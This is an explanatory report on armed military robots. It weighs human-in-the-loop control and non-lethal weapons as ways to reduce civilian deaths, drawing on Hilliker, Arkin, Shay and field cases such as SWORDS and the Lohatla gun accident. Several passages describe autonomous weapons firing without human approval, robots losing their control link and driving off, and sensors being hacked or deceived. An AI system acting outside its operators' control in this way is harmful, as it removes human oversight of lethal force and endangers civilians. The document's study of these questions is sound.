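# Human control and non-lethal weapons as ways to keep military robots from killing civilians

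## Human control, non-lethal weapons and the cost of a civilian death

Military robots are uncrewed machines that sense their surroundings, process what they sense and act on it. *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009) cites news reports that by 2007 the United States had sent more than 5,000 of them to Iraq and Afghanistan, where they had neutralised some 10,000 roadside bombs. Some military robots carry weapons. A person steers a remotely operated robot and fires its weapon over a radio or cable link, whereas an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human approval. Either kind can kill a civilian by mistake, and the operation may then also lose the public support it depends on. *Should We Turn the Robots Loose?* (Hilliker, 2010), a paper for the US Naval War College, proposes lowering that risk by keeping a person in control of the trigger or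 by arming the robot with something that seldom kills, such as a Taser.

### One engagement at a gate

In a hypothetical case, a tracked robot guards the gate of an army base on the edge of a town. It carries a camera, a loudspeaker and a machine gun, and its operator sits in a bunker a few hundred metres away. A car turns off the main road towards the gate and does not slow down.

The engagement that follows has five steps. First, the robot's sensors detect something moving. Second, a person or a machine has to work out what it is (a car with one occupant) and why it is there (to attack with a bomb, to make a delivery, or because the driver missed the sign). The third step is the decision to shoot, warn again or wait, under the rules of engagement, which are a commander's orders on when, against whom and how force may be used. Fourth, if the decision is to shoot, the weapon fires. The last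 step is to check whether the car has stopped, whether anyone needs a medic and whether a second burst is necessary.

Most of the danger to civilians comes from identification, because a camera shows a person's shape and movement but not what they intend. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives the example of a child crouched by a roadside, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb and would look much the same from a distance in each case.

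A person can stand in different places relative to these steps:

- **In the loop.** The robot may detect the car and suggest what it is, but the gun cannot fire until the operator approves that particular use of force. If the operator hesitates, or the radio link drops, nobody gets shot.
- **On the loop.** The robot can go through all five steps by itself while the operator watches and can stop it. Here hesitation or a dropped link has the opposite result, and the gun fires.
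- **Out of the loop.** The robot goes through all five steps and nobody is watching in a position to intervene. People have still made choices earlier, such as where the robot stands, during which hours it is active and what counts as a target.

The US Department of Defense uses different terms. Its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon needs no such selection, and an operator-supervised one is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end the engagement. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous and "on the loop" with operator-supervised. The mismatch could matter at a gate, because a semi-autonomous weapon may time its own shot as long as a person picked the target.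 An operator could mark the car at 100 metres and the robot could fire at 40, when the driver might be braking hard with both hands visible, so the operator would not strictly be in the loop when the gun fired.

The same machine can also switch between these arrangements. According to Hilliker, the SGR-A1, a guard robot that Samsung built for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, has one mode that requires human consent to lethal force and another that does not. It is the closest real example to the robot at the gate. Just Security describes a newer case, the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target. A new setting or standing order can therefore change a person's degree of control overnight, even if the hardware stays the same.

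Human approval does not guarantee the right decision either. In August 2009 Ramos, then leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, authorised fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all indicated that enemy fighters were approaching. The shots hit the wrong place and wounded two fellow Rangers. A second judgement catches an error only if it draws on something the first one missed, and Ramos had received no conflicting evidence. The operator in the bunker could be in much the same position if the only view of the car comes from the robot's own camera and the software has already put a red box around it. Ramos still wants people to make the lethal decisions in close ground combat, with software to inform them, for example by flagging contradictions in the evidence.

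An autonomous weapon at a gate with civilian traffic would be unusual today. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), armies typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a human supervisor who can intervene. The ICRC also warns that these limits are loosening.

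### The response-time budget

Keeping a person in the loop takes time, and the threat limits how much time there is. For a remotely operated or human-approved robot to stop an attack, the following has to hold:

*sensing + link to the operator + human decision + link back + weapon action < time until the threat does harm*

In an invented example, a car comes into view 120 metres from the gate at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), so it will arrive in 8 seconds. Sensing takes 1 second, the link half a second each way, the operator 4 seconds, and the gun another second to aim, fire and take effect. The total is 7 seconds, and the car stops 15 metres short of the gate. If a bend in the road hides the car until it is 60 metres away, it arrives in 4 seconds, and the same sequence takes 3 seconds too long. Everything except the human decision takes 3 seconds, so to stop the car before the gate, the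 operator has less than one second to tell a bomber from someone running late. Real delays depend on the equipment and the terrain, but the same calculation applies.

Lin and colleagues noted that armies may deploy robots precisely because they act faster than people, so requiring a person to monitor every action can cancel the advantage. Their example of a weapon that acts without such control is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can shoot at incoming missiles without anyone's approval. Few people would want it to wait, but a car on a road is harder to judge than a missile flying towards a warship, because there are many innocent reasons for a car to be there.

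Smithers (2012), in *Killer Robots*, a thesis at the Canadian Forces College, recommends putting a person on the loop, as a supervisor with a veto, until lethal robots can operate reliably within the laws of war. Under the time budget at the gate, a veto can stop the first shot only when there is also time to ask permission, assuming that refusing takes a person as long as approving. With the car at 60 metres, the robot has to fire within 3 seconds of the car's appearance, but the operator's veto arrives at 6 seconds, after sensing, two link delays and 4 seconds of thought. With the car at 120 metres, the robot can wait until the seventh second, which leaves enough time for either a veto or an approval.

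The veto still has some value. An operator who has been watching the road may react sooner than one who is asked for approval without having watched, and can stop a second burst or shut down a malfunctioning robot. The Pentagon's definition requires only that operators can end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which may allow for the death of one driver.

Commanders can also increase the time available, which is the right-hand side of the inequality. Concrete blocks that slow the car to 5 metres per second raise it from 4 seconds to 12. A warning zone, which Smithers proposes for low-risk situations, could allow the first challenge to happen early enough that a mistake is still easy to correct. Where only the robot is in danger, it can hold its fire because it has no life to lose. Lin and colleagues take that idea from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, but doubt that armies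 will be so patient with machines that cost from $100,000 to several million dollars and that an enemy might capture. The argument is also limited at a gate, because the people behind the robot may be in danger too.

Sometimes the attacker sets the pace. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it. The time pressure in that situation comes from the speed at which the attacker's own system produces targets, not from an immediate threat such as an approaching car, and the attacker could choose to slow down.

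### Weapons meant not to kill

The other remedy is to arm robots with non-lethal weapons, which doesn't change who or what decides to fire but makes a wrong decision less likely to kill. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013) defines these weapons as those "explicitly designed and primarily employed to incapacitate" people or equipment immediately while minimising deaths, permanent injuries and unwanted damage. Their effects are meant to be relatively reversible. Besides Tasers, which fire wired darts that make muscles contract, the category includes dazzling lights and beams of millimetre waves that heat the skin until people move away.

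Weapons are classed as lethal or non-lethal by their intended purpose. A Taser is therefore still a non-lethal weapon when it kills someone, just as a rifle is still a lethal weapon when the victim is shot in the leg and walks again. The Pentagon's policy is that non-lethal weapons lower the probability of death but are not intended to remove the risk entirely, so "less likely to kill" would be a more accurate name.

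It helps to write down what each remedy acts on. Over a year at the gate,

*expected civilian deaths from the robot's fire = harmless people who approach × chance that the robot fires at one of them × chance that the shot kills*

Human control reduces the middle term of the formula, and a non-lethal weapon reduces the last. Cutting either chance to a tenth cuts deaths to a tenth, and cutting both to a tenth cuts deaths to a hundredth. This assumes that people would use a non-lethal weapon the same way they use a lethal one, which is doubtful. An operator with a Taser may fire sooner and at more people, since a mistake does less harm. The formula also leaves out people who die because the robot failed to stop a real bomber, and a weapon that stops a man on foot may not stop a car.

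Who decides to fire and what the robot fires are separate choices. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy also separates them, and it applies to force that is "lethal or non-lethal". The table below puts "on the loop" and "out of the loop" in the same row because in both the robot can fire without human approval.

| | Machine gun | Non-lethal weapon |
|---|---|---|
| **A person must approve each shot** | Slower. A person can catch a misidentification, but one that gets through will probably kill. | Slower, and may not stop a determined attacker. Lowest risk of killing a civilian. |
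| **The robot can fire by itself** | Fast. Any misidentification can kill before anyone reacts. | Fast, but may not stop a determined attacker. Misidentifications hurt people and occasionally kill them. |

### What the law asks of the person at the gate

Two duties in the law of armed conflict apply here, distinction and precaution. Distinction means that the parties must at all times tell civilians from combatants and direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are also protected. Precaution means taking care beforehand. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, codifies this duty most fully. Its measures include verifying the target, giving effective warning and choosing means and methods, according to *Principle of precautions* from CCDCOE,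 a NATO-affiliated research centre. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, points out that the duty also exists in customary law and has a defensive half. An army must protect the civilians under its own control from the effects of attacks, which is harder if it puts a military gate next to a market.

Hilliker's remedies fit into this list fairly easily. An operator who looks again before approving a shot is verifying the target, and a commander who issues a Taser instead of a gun is choosing a different means.

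Autonomy makes both duties harder to meet. The ICRC holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot hand that judgement to a machine. With an autonomous weapon, they can judge only before they switch it on, so they must consider every strike that might follow. An officer who activates the robot at six in the morning would have to judge in advance every shot it might fire until it is switched off, at drivers and pedestrians who have not yet left home. The ICRC considers this difficult if not impossible when the targets are human beings, and has proposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people. Existing law does not mention autonomous weapons by name.

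### Why one death can matter so much

A killing can be lawful, or at least an honest mistake, and still do the operation great harm. Strategic communications is the military term for a government's effort to win and keep the support of the publics an operation depends on: the local population, voters at home and allied countries. The importance of that support varies with the kind of war. In a tank battle in open desert, the local population has little influence on who wins. In counterinsurgency, a campaign against armed rebels, winning local support is a main objective because residents choose whom to shelter, whom to inform on and which side to join. If the driver at the gate was a schoolteacher, the army loses goodwill beyond the driver's family, and a phone video can also lose it support among people who have never seen the town.

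Before armed robots arrived, officers already spoke of the "strategic corporal", a junior soldier whose decision at a checkpoint can have consequences for the whole campaign. Hilliker sees the autonomous robot as a new strategic corporal and expects its mistakes to do disproportionate damage, as reporters and enemy propagandists race to tell the story of the American robot that went rogue. Lin and colleagues give some reason to be cautious about this prediction of how people would react. They imagine a robot in a building known to harbour terrorists, and a girl who runs towards it after a ball. Killing her would cause outrage, but a frightened soldier might well have shot her too. They also point out that, even if no one is killed, people may be slower to trust an occupying force that patrols their streets with machines.

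In its non-lethal weapons policy, the Pentagon advises planners to consider including these weapons in the communications part of their plans, with "gaining trust of the populace" among the aims. If the campaign depends on the town's trust, it may make sense for the commander at the gate to reverse the usual priorities and accept a greater risk to the soldiers behind it to avoid killing a harmless driver.

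## The 2010 Naval War College proposal

Jesse Hilliker, a lieutenant commander in the US Navy, wrote *Should We Turn the Robots Loose?* in May 2010 as coursework for the Naval War College. Congress had set targets for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be uncrewed by 2010, and a third of the ground combat vehicles in the army's modernisation programme by 2015. The Pentagon also wanted these machines to do more by themselves. Hilliker expected commanders would soon have robots that could decide on their own to kill, and he tried to work out which operations the robots were suitable for.

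### From robot errors to a rule for planners

The argument starts with the benefits of robots, which take over dull, dirty or dangerous work. For Hilliker, the main benefit is that fewer soldiers get hurt. The paper retells the story of a Navy chief in Iraq who was relieved to be writing about a loss to a robot manufacturer in Boston and not to a farmhouse in Iowa.

An armed robot that makes its own decisions will sooner or later kill the wrong person. A small coding error can have drastic effects, and radio interference can cut a robot off from its operator. Operators of three different robots told the writer Peter Singer that interference had made them lose control. Some robots stop when this happens, but others drive off the road or come back towards their own side.

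Enemies can also deliberately cause errors by deceiving a robot's sensors or taking over its controls, or they can stage an incident. Hilliker cites a fictional scenario from the *Armed Forces Journal* in which insurgents make it look as if a robot has killed a bystander. Investigators eventually discover the trick, but by then the United Nations is looking into the killings and the army has taken all its robots out of service.

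Hilliker next claims that a robot's mistake does more damage than the same mistake by a soldier, but the evidence is thin. Hilliker's examples of acts that turned the public against a war are the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. People committed both, so they show that outrage can weaken a war effort, but not that robots would provoke more of it. For that, Hilliker relies on an opinion survey and experts' predictions. The survey came from a project described in Ronald Arkin's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), and more than half of its respondents rejected killing by autonomous robots. Some experts thought that people would see the robots as Terminators or monsters. Others thought that the robots would be taken as a sign that Americans feared casualties, which would encourage terrorism.

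If all these steps hold, planners have to compare two quantities:

*use autonomous lethal robots if the value of the casualties they save > the cost of the communications setbacks they cause*

Hilliker expects the right-hand side to be small in total war, so commanders can accept mistakes, hacking and deception in exchange for protecting their own troops. In counterinsurgency it is large, and a human should stay in the loop. In either case, senior commanders should decide whether to use autonomous robots at all.

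The paper's recommendation about Tasers is a single line in its closing list. Where military casualties are more acceptable than civilian ones, it advises planners to avoid autonomous lethal robots and to consider "Tasers in place of guns" or a human in the loop. The paper argues briefly for human control, but it mentions Tasers only once more, when it defines a non-lethal robot. It doesn't discuss whether a Taser would stop an attacker or what the public would think if a robot's Taser killed someone.

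The left-hand side of the rule is also flawed, because it should count only the casualties that autonomy prevents beyond those prevented by remote control. Robots prevent casualties by keeping soldiers away from danger, and Hilliker acknowledges that remotely operated robots do this too. Autonomy might prevent more, for example because the robot shoots sooner or keeps working when the radio link fails. If it prevents few additional casualties, keeping a human in the loop would be a sensible precaution even in total war. If it prevents many, human control could lead to substantially more casualties in a counterinsurgency as well.

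The two sides of the rule also overlap. Hilliker notes that low casualties may help maintain public support at home for a long campaign, so a soldier's death is also a communications setback.

### How armed robots might look to local people

In 2007 Matt Armstrong, who wrote the blog MountainRunner, had asked more broadly what people would think of armed robots even if the robots made no mistakes. That October he published six draft findings from an informal online survey on unmanned warfare. Anyone who followed the link could take part, so the findings are respondents' predictions of how local people would react, not reports from them.

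One prediction was that robots would make the United States look less committed. If Americans will not risk their own soldiers, local people may conclude that the mission isn't important, or that Americans value their own lives more than the lives of the people they came to protect. Another was that robots would remove the daily contact through which soldiers build trust, pick up information and get to know a street. MountainRunner compares this to using an armoured vehicle instead of an open jeep, whose crew can hardly avoid talking to people, and says American city police patrol on foot for similar reasons.

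Neither of Hilliker's remedies would help with this. A robot at the gate with a Taser and a careful operator might never kill anyone, but the townspeople could still resent that the soldiers never come out. If so, armed robots reduce public support by an amount that depends on how many there are and how long they stay, in addition to any support lost with each death.

The draft findings partly agree with Hilliker about errors. They predict worse press after a technical failure because the United States would seem to "hide behind" technology. Officials would also probably explain the accident in a way that satisfied Americans but might not satisfy the victim's neighbours. But MountainRunner is less confident about human control, since a remote operator will miss much of what a soldier on the spot would notice. The findings also suggest that robots make war look like less of a burden, so governments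 may use force more often. An army that halved its mistakes per engagement but fought twice as many engagements could then kill as many civilians as before.

### Arkin's case for machines without fear or anger

The opposing view is that people are the greater danger and that a well-designed machine would kill fewer civilians. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin's standard is whether robots can behave better than human soldiers in the same circumstances. He does not expect them to behave perfectly, and he thinks soldiers' conduct is a fairly low standard to beat.

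Much of the evidence comes from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it wasn't necessary. Fewer than half (47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines) thought noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% would have treated all of them as insurgents. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels, and losing a team member was also associated with more violations. Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to follow the laws of war under such strain, even with training.

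A robot can hold its fire when it alone is in danger, and it need not be angry or frightened. It also need not ignore information that contradicts earlier assumptions, as people under stress tend to do. Arkin expects future robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information from many sources faster than a soldier could. Robots could also report violations by the soldiers around them. In the Surgeon General's survey, 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines would not commit to reporting a comrade who had hurt or killed an innocent person, so a witness without loyalty to the unit might change how troops behave.

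Arkin also gives a reason to doubt that remote control is the answer. Distance makes killing easier, and operators in Nevada who drop bombs on Afghanistan may lose the sense that they are killing people. Keeping a human in the loop therefore adds a second judgement, but the person making it may feel little about the consequences.

The survey is good evidence that many soldiers behaved badly or tolerated bad behaviour. It is much weaker evidence about honest mistakes, which are the main danger at the gate. A machine without anger would not kick a prisoner out of anger, but it could still mistake a late schoolteacher for a bomber. Fear does contribute to mistakes, but an operator in a bunker has less to fear than a soldier standing in the road, so remote control already provides some of the benefit that Arkin hopes for. It is still difficult to tell who is a combatant. Arkin lists software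 that can do this better than people among the unsolved "daunting problems", along with translating the laws of war into a form a machine can use and making clear who is responsible when a robot kills.

The practical part of Arkin's project was an "ethical governor", software that checks the robot's intended use of force before the weapon fires. According to Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*, the governor first checks whether a human has obligated the robot to engage the target, then whether any prohibition applies. In Arkin, Ulam and Duncan's *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, each constraint has a text and a logical form that the software can evaluate. If the governor intervenes, it sends the problem back to the planning software so that the robot can look for another course of action, and it warns the operator about the possible violation.

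At the gate, the obligation might be to stop vehicles that attack the base, and the prohibition never to fire at civilians. The governor could apply both rules correctly and still kill the schoolteacher if the vision software had classified the driver as an attacker, because only the obligation would then apply.

Arkin's design also lets a human operator stop the robot from firing by pressing what he compares to a big red "don't shoot" button. An operator can overrule the robot when it refuses to fire, but this is harder. Communications of the ACM reports that it takes the approval of two people and sends a message to military lawyers.

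### Hilliker's reply, and the governor since 2009

Hilliker presents Arkin's case as the main counterargument and answers that programming in the rules and removing emotion may reduce wrongful killings but cannot eliminate them. He quotes the director of a robotics laboratory at MIT, who expected many failures because designers would not have people in mind. Hilliker adds that robotics experts tend to overlook the consequences for an army, which may face an investigation, extra oversight and a loss of public support after each incident.

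This reply does not fully answer Arkin's argument, because Arkin had already conceded that robots would make mistakes and claimed only that they could make fewer than soldiers. The reply works if a robot's mistake is also more damaging than a person's. Suppose human-controlled weapons would kill ten civilians during a campaign and autonomous ones would kill five, but each killing by an autonomous weapon loses three times as much public support. The damage is then 10 units with human control and 15 without it. More generally, if a killing by an autonomous weapon does *k* times the damage, autonomous weapons help the campaign only if they cut deaths to less than 1/*k* of the number under human control.

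In this example, Arkin would choose the autonomous weapons and Hilliker the human-controlled ones, and Hilliker's choice would lead to five more civilian deaths. The paper does not discuss this possibility. It aims to protect the operation, which usually means protecting civilians, but if the public judges machines more harshly than people, the choice that protects the operation can lead to more civilian deaths.

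Armstrong's findings raise a different objection to Arkin. Engineers were designing robots' rules of engagement around the laws of war, and MountainRunner argues that this ignores how people perceive what the robots do. A robot could stay within the law each time it fired and still turn a town against the army. This is a reason for rules stricter than the law requires, which a governor could in principle also enforce.

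According to Communications of the ACM, the US Army gave Arkin's work a three-year grant of $300,000, far less than any of his earlier defence grants, and Arkin described the usual response to a finished project as "little or no feedback". In the final report, Arkin says the team tested the governor in simulation on an autonomous fixed-wing aircraft. The team also built a demonstration of artificial guilt, a value that changes the robot's later behaviour according to its simulated emotional state. Arkin ran the laboratory at Georgia Tech until 2022 and is now a professor emeritus, according to IEEE's *Ronald Arkin*.

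Other researchers have developed the idea further. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces this work from the governor to "consequence engines", which simulate the results of each possible action and filter out the unacceptable ones, and then to methods for proving mathematically that such software makes the decisions it should. Newer versions combine a learned estimate of risk with explicit rules. *Mechanical Conscience* proposes judging a machine's behaviour over time by adding up its deviations, whereas earlier systems judged single actions or short plans. Some of this work has nothing to do with war, such as *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026), which is about robots that handle objects.

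Military work continues too. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes how to test an invented autonomous weapon under rules of engagement by running a digital copy of it through varied simulated situations. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded *REBAR* (2026), a benchmark meant to assess whether autonomous systems are ethically ready for use. Simulations and benchmarks can show whether a governor follows its rules, but they are weaker evidence of whether a robot would recognise a civilian on a real street. Contrary to Hilliker, a later Naval War College paper, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, recommends removing the human from the loop to save lives.

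### A factory survey and an anti-aircraft gun

Hilliker cites a survey, reported by Singer, to show that robots fail. It found that 4% of American factories with robots had had a major robotic accident. The paper later calls this a 4% "major robotics mishap" rate, which industry may accept but a commander may not. A mishap rate for robots is very different from the survey's figure, which counts factories, because a factory may have many robots that run for years.

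The survey's 4% figure is no guide to how often a military robot would shoot the wrong person. If 100 factories each had 50 robots, every robot worked 250 shifts a year for ten years, and four of the factories had one major accident each, the survey figure would be 4%, but the rate would be 4 accidents in 12.5 million robot shifts, or about one in 3 million. An armed robot might do far worse, since factory robots don't have to decide whether a stranger is dangerous.

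The paper's example of a weapon that fired by itself is an automated anti-aircraft gun in South Africa. In Hilliker's account, a software glitch caused the gun to fire wildly during an exercise in October 2007 until it had used up 500 rounds. It killed 9 people and wounded 14, and several operators died while trying to shut it down. Lin and colleagues also cite the accident, as the failure of a "semi-autonomous robotic cannon".

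This story closely resembles what newspapers printed the next day. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a computerised gun that, taken over by a "computer gremlin", swung through 360 degrees and emptied two 250-round magazines while an officer tried in vain to turn it off.

The official account soon changed. In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007), Lekota, the defence minister, told parliament that eight guns had stood in a row, all on their manual setting, in which the crew aims the gun and then clamps the barrel in place. The gun at the right end jammed and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung left and one barrel fired a burst of 15 to 20 shots along the row, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

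A board of inquiry reported in January 2008. According to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, it found that a mechanical part had broken where a selector lever met the gearbox that turns the gun. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa about a pin failure in another country. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reported that both the board and the police had ruled out a software fault.

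The length of the burst is harder to establish. Lekota's statement gives it as under a second, and the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) gives an eighth of a second. Engelbrecht reports that the minister described eight shells in two seconds. At the 550 rounds a minute that Hosken and colleagues gave, 15 to 20 shots would take about two seconds, and 500 rounds would take almost a minute. In any of the later versions, the crew had practically no time to react.

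Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, disputed the board's conclusion. He told Engelbrecht that there must have been negligence, because end-stops that limit how far the gun can turn had apparently not been in place. He had also told ITWeb that he had seen such a gun go out of control several times during trials of an upgrade, and had heard that the manufacturer had warned against fully automatic control. The full report might have settled the matter, but it was still unpublished when an opposition politician demanded its release, according to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*.

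According to the published findings, the gun failed mechanically after its crew had already decided to fire. Requiring a person's approval would not have saved anyone, but a solid metal part in the right place might have. The board's findings had been public for two years when Hilliker wrote. In the paper's other main example of a fatal error, the 1988 shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655, a human crew also approved the shot.

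### Deaths and setbacks in a simple model

A small model adapts the earlier formula for deaths at the gate to a whole campaign and adds the damage to public support. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from Hilliker's paper:

*deaths = engagements × error rate × chance that an error kills*

*setback = deaths × damage per death*

Here, an engagement is one use of the weapon, and an error is a use on a harmless person. The starting point is an autonomous robot that fires a gun in 1,000 engagements. It hits a harmless person in 2% of them and kills 70% of these people.

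| | Engagements | Error rate | Chance that an error kills | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous robot with a gun | 1,000 | 2% | 70% | 14 |
| Human approval halves the errors | 1,000 | 1% | 70% | 7 |
| Non-lethal weapon, no human approval | 1,000 | 2% | 1% | 0.2 |
| The same weapon, used five times as often | 5,000 | 2% | 1% | 1 |

As at the gate, human approval is meant to lower the error rate, and a non-lethal weapon is meant to lower the chance that an error kills. If Hilliker is right that the public reacts worse to robots that act alone, human approval also lowers the damage per death. For example, if each killing does three units of damage when the robot acts autonomously and one unit when a person approved it, and human approval halves deaths from 14 to 7, the setback falls from 42 units to 7.

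The non-lethal weapon still does better, with 3 units, when the robot uses it five times as often. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that the weapon kills only 1% of the people it hits. At 10%, the same use would kill ten people, more than the gun would with human approval.

The model also counts only deaths. If the non-lethal weapon is used five times as often as the autonomous gun, it hits 100 harmless people, compared with 20 for the gun. One of the 100 dies, and the 99 survivors may have video of what happened. Leaving aside the six people the gun wounds, the non-lethal weapon would harm public support more than the gun if each of those 99 incidents did more than about 13% as much damage as a death.

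The model also leaves out how much the remedies would reduce capability and slow responses, which Hilliker does not measure either. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 engagements are real attacks and that the autonomous gun stops them all. If waiting for approval lets five attackers through and each kills two soldiers, the army loses ten soldiers to save seven civilians. A commander would accept that trade only if a civilian death harmed the operation at least 1.4 times as much as a soldier's death, which is plausible in a counterinsurgency and unlikely in total war. If a non-lethal weapon let 25 attackers through, 50 soldiers would die to save 13 civilians, and the ratio would have to be almost four. To apply Hilliker's rule, a commander would need real figures for how many attackers each remedy lets through, which are not in the paper.

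## Armed ground robots in Iraq

The US Army sent three armed robots to Iraq in the summer of 2007. Each was a small tracked machine with a light machine gun on top, a type the Army called SWORDS (Special Weapons Observation Remote Direct-Action System). A soldier steered the robot and fired its gun from a terminal, so a human was in the loop for every shot. The robots never fired in combat, and accounts differ on why.

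### Three robots behind sandbags

SWORDS was an armed version of the Talon, a robot that soldiers already used against roadside bombs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*, the manufacturer Foster-Miller and Army engineers spent six months and about $2 million arming a Talon. Each armed robot cost $200,000. The inventors imagined SWORDS patrolling streets and entering buildings ahead of the infantry.

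In spring 2008 the magazine Popular Mechanics reported, only partly correctly, that the Army had withdrawn the robots almost immediately because a gun had started moving without a command. *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008), a post on WIRED's defence blog Danger Room, reported that Kevin Fahey, the Army official whom the magazine had quoted, said the robots were still deployed. Foster-Miller's spokesperson called the story "an urban legend" but acknowledged three uncommanded movements, all before a safety certification in 2006. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint caused another. In the third, a robot slid downhill after its motor overheated and shut off because it had been standing on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours.

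Magnuson reported in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* that the robots were still in Iraq, but in fixed positions behind sandbags, because senior Army leaders did not feel safe sending them on combat missions. A Foster-Miller executive asked why the Army didn't just put the gun on a tripod, then. Fahey told a conference that the turret had moved without a command and that "everybody lost confidence in it", although the gun had never fired by itself. He blamed rushed development that had skipped thorough engineering.

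Almost a decade later, Magnuson wrote in the column *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that it was the chassis that had moved, during a demonstration for senior officers shortly before the robots left for Iraq. That is hard to reconcile with Foster-Miller's claim that every incident came before the 2006 certification. The company had a product to defend, and the column relied on memories of an old story, so it is hard to tell which is right. Shay (2010), in *Pandora's Box*, a paper for the Naval War College, writes that the Army never publicly explained exactly what happened. An Army official would say only that technical issues remained, that SWORDS had no funding, and that soldiers had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty.

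The Army approved 80 more robots but never built them. By August 2007 they were on hold "due to limited funding", as Ward (2007) reported in *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready*. At $200,000 each they would have cost about $16 million, a small sum for an army fighting two wars, and the Army could probably have found the money if commanders had badly wanted the robots.

The trial therefore produced almost no evidence on whether human control protects civilians, because the robots never fired their guns. It did expose a gap in that protection, since an operator who controls the trigger does not necessarily control where the barrel points. A turret that swings during a burst could kill someone the operator never aimed at. Fahey also warned that one really bad accident could keep armed robots out of service for 10 to 20 years. Hilliker worried about losing the public's trust after a death, but commanders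 stopped trusting SWORDS even though it had hurt no one.

### MAARS and its non-lethal loads

Foster-Miller's next armed robot was MAARS, the Modular Advanced Armed Robotic System. Foster-Miller's parent company, QinetiQ North America (2008), announced in June 2008 that it had shipped the first one to the US military. MAARS is larger than its predecessor, weighing up to 167 kg fully loaded, and can work more than a kilometre from its operator. It operates only while it receives coded instructions, so it should not keep fighting on its own if the link drops.

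Hilliker's suggestion of a robot with a non-lethal weapon was thus already partly in production when he made it in 2010. The manufacturer's data sheet, QinetiQ's *MAARS Modular Advanced Armed Robotic System* (2021), lists options that follow an escalation of force, the sequence of warnings and lesser measures that soldiers go through before shooting to kill:

| Category on the data sheet | What MAARS can use |
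|---|---|
| Non-lethal | The operator's voice over a loudspeaker, recorded messages, a siren, eye-safe lasers that disorient people |
| Less-lethal | 40 mm grenades with sponge, buckshot, tear gas, smoke, star clusters or illumination |
| Lethal | 40 mm high-explosive grenades of three kinds, and a machine gun with 450 rounds |

The list does not include a Taser, and buckshot is a strange entry in the middle row because it is ordinarily meant to kill. Hilliker also wanted Tasers *in place of* guns, whereas MAARS can carry the gentler options alongside a machine gun. These options let an operator at the gate warn a driver, but a wrong decision can still lead to machine-gun fire. The 40 mm launchers also take both sponge and high-explosive grenades, so loading or selecting the wrong one could kill a person the operator meant only to knock down.

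The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory funded a firing demonstration of MAARS in a mock village at Fort Benning in 2010. But several years later, Magnuson reported that the US military had no armed ground robots in its inventory and no established programme to buy any.

### Shay's case against a human at the controls

Lisa Shay, then a lieutenant colonel in the US Army, wrote *Pandora's Box* in October 2010, five months after Hilliker's paper and at the same college. Shay assumed that a human would be in the loop, as in Hilliker's paper, but still concluded that commanders should not use armed ground robots in Iraq or Afghanistan.

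Shay's legal argument is about what the operator can perceive. A soldier in a doorway can use all five senses, but a robot's operator has only its sensors, usually a camera and a microphone. The camera has a lower resolution and a narrower field of view than the eye. In 2010 the operator was also close to the robot, often within a few dozen yards in a town, because concrete, stone and steel weaken the radio signal. An operator that close may also be in danger, and has to watch the street as well as the screen. Shay expected the poor view and the distraction to cause more mistakes about who was a combatant, and therefore more unlawful killings.

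Shay also argued that the robots would damage a counterinsurgency even when they shot the right person. Under the Army's own manual, soldiers should protect people's dignity as well as their lives and property, and driving a robot into a family's home and opening fire does little to protect their dignity. According to the manual, it also matters who uses force. Shay thought people would conclude from the use of a machine that the United States would rather risk killing innocents than have its own soldiers hurt, and that it cared little about their security. In 2007, the respondents to MountainRunner's survey had predicted a similar reaction.

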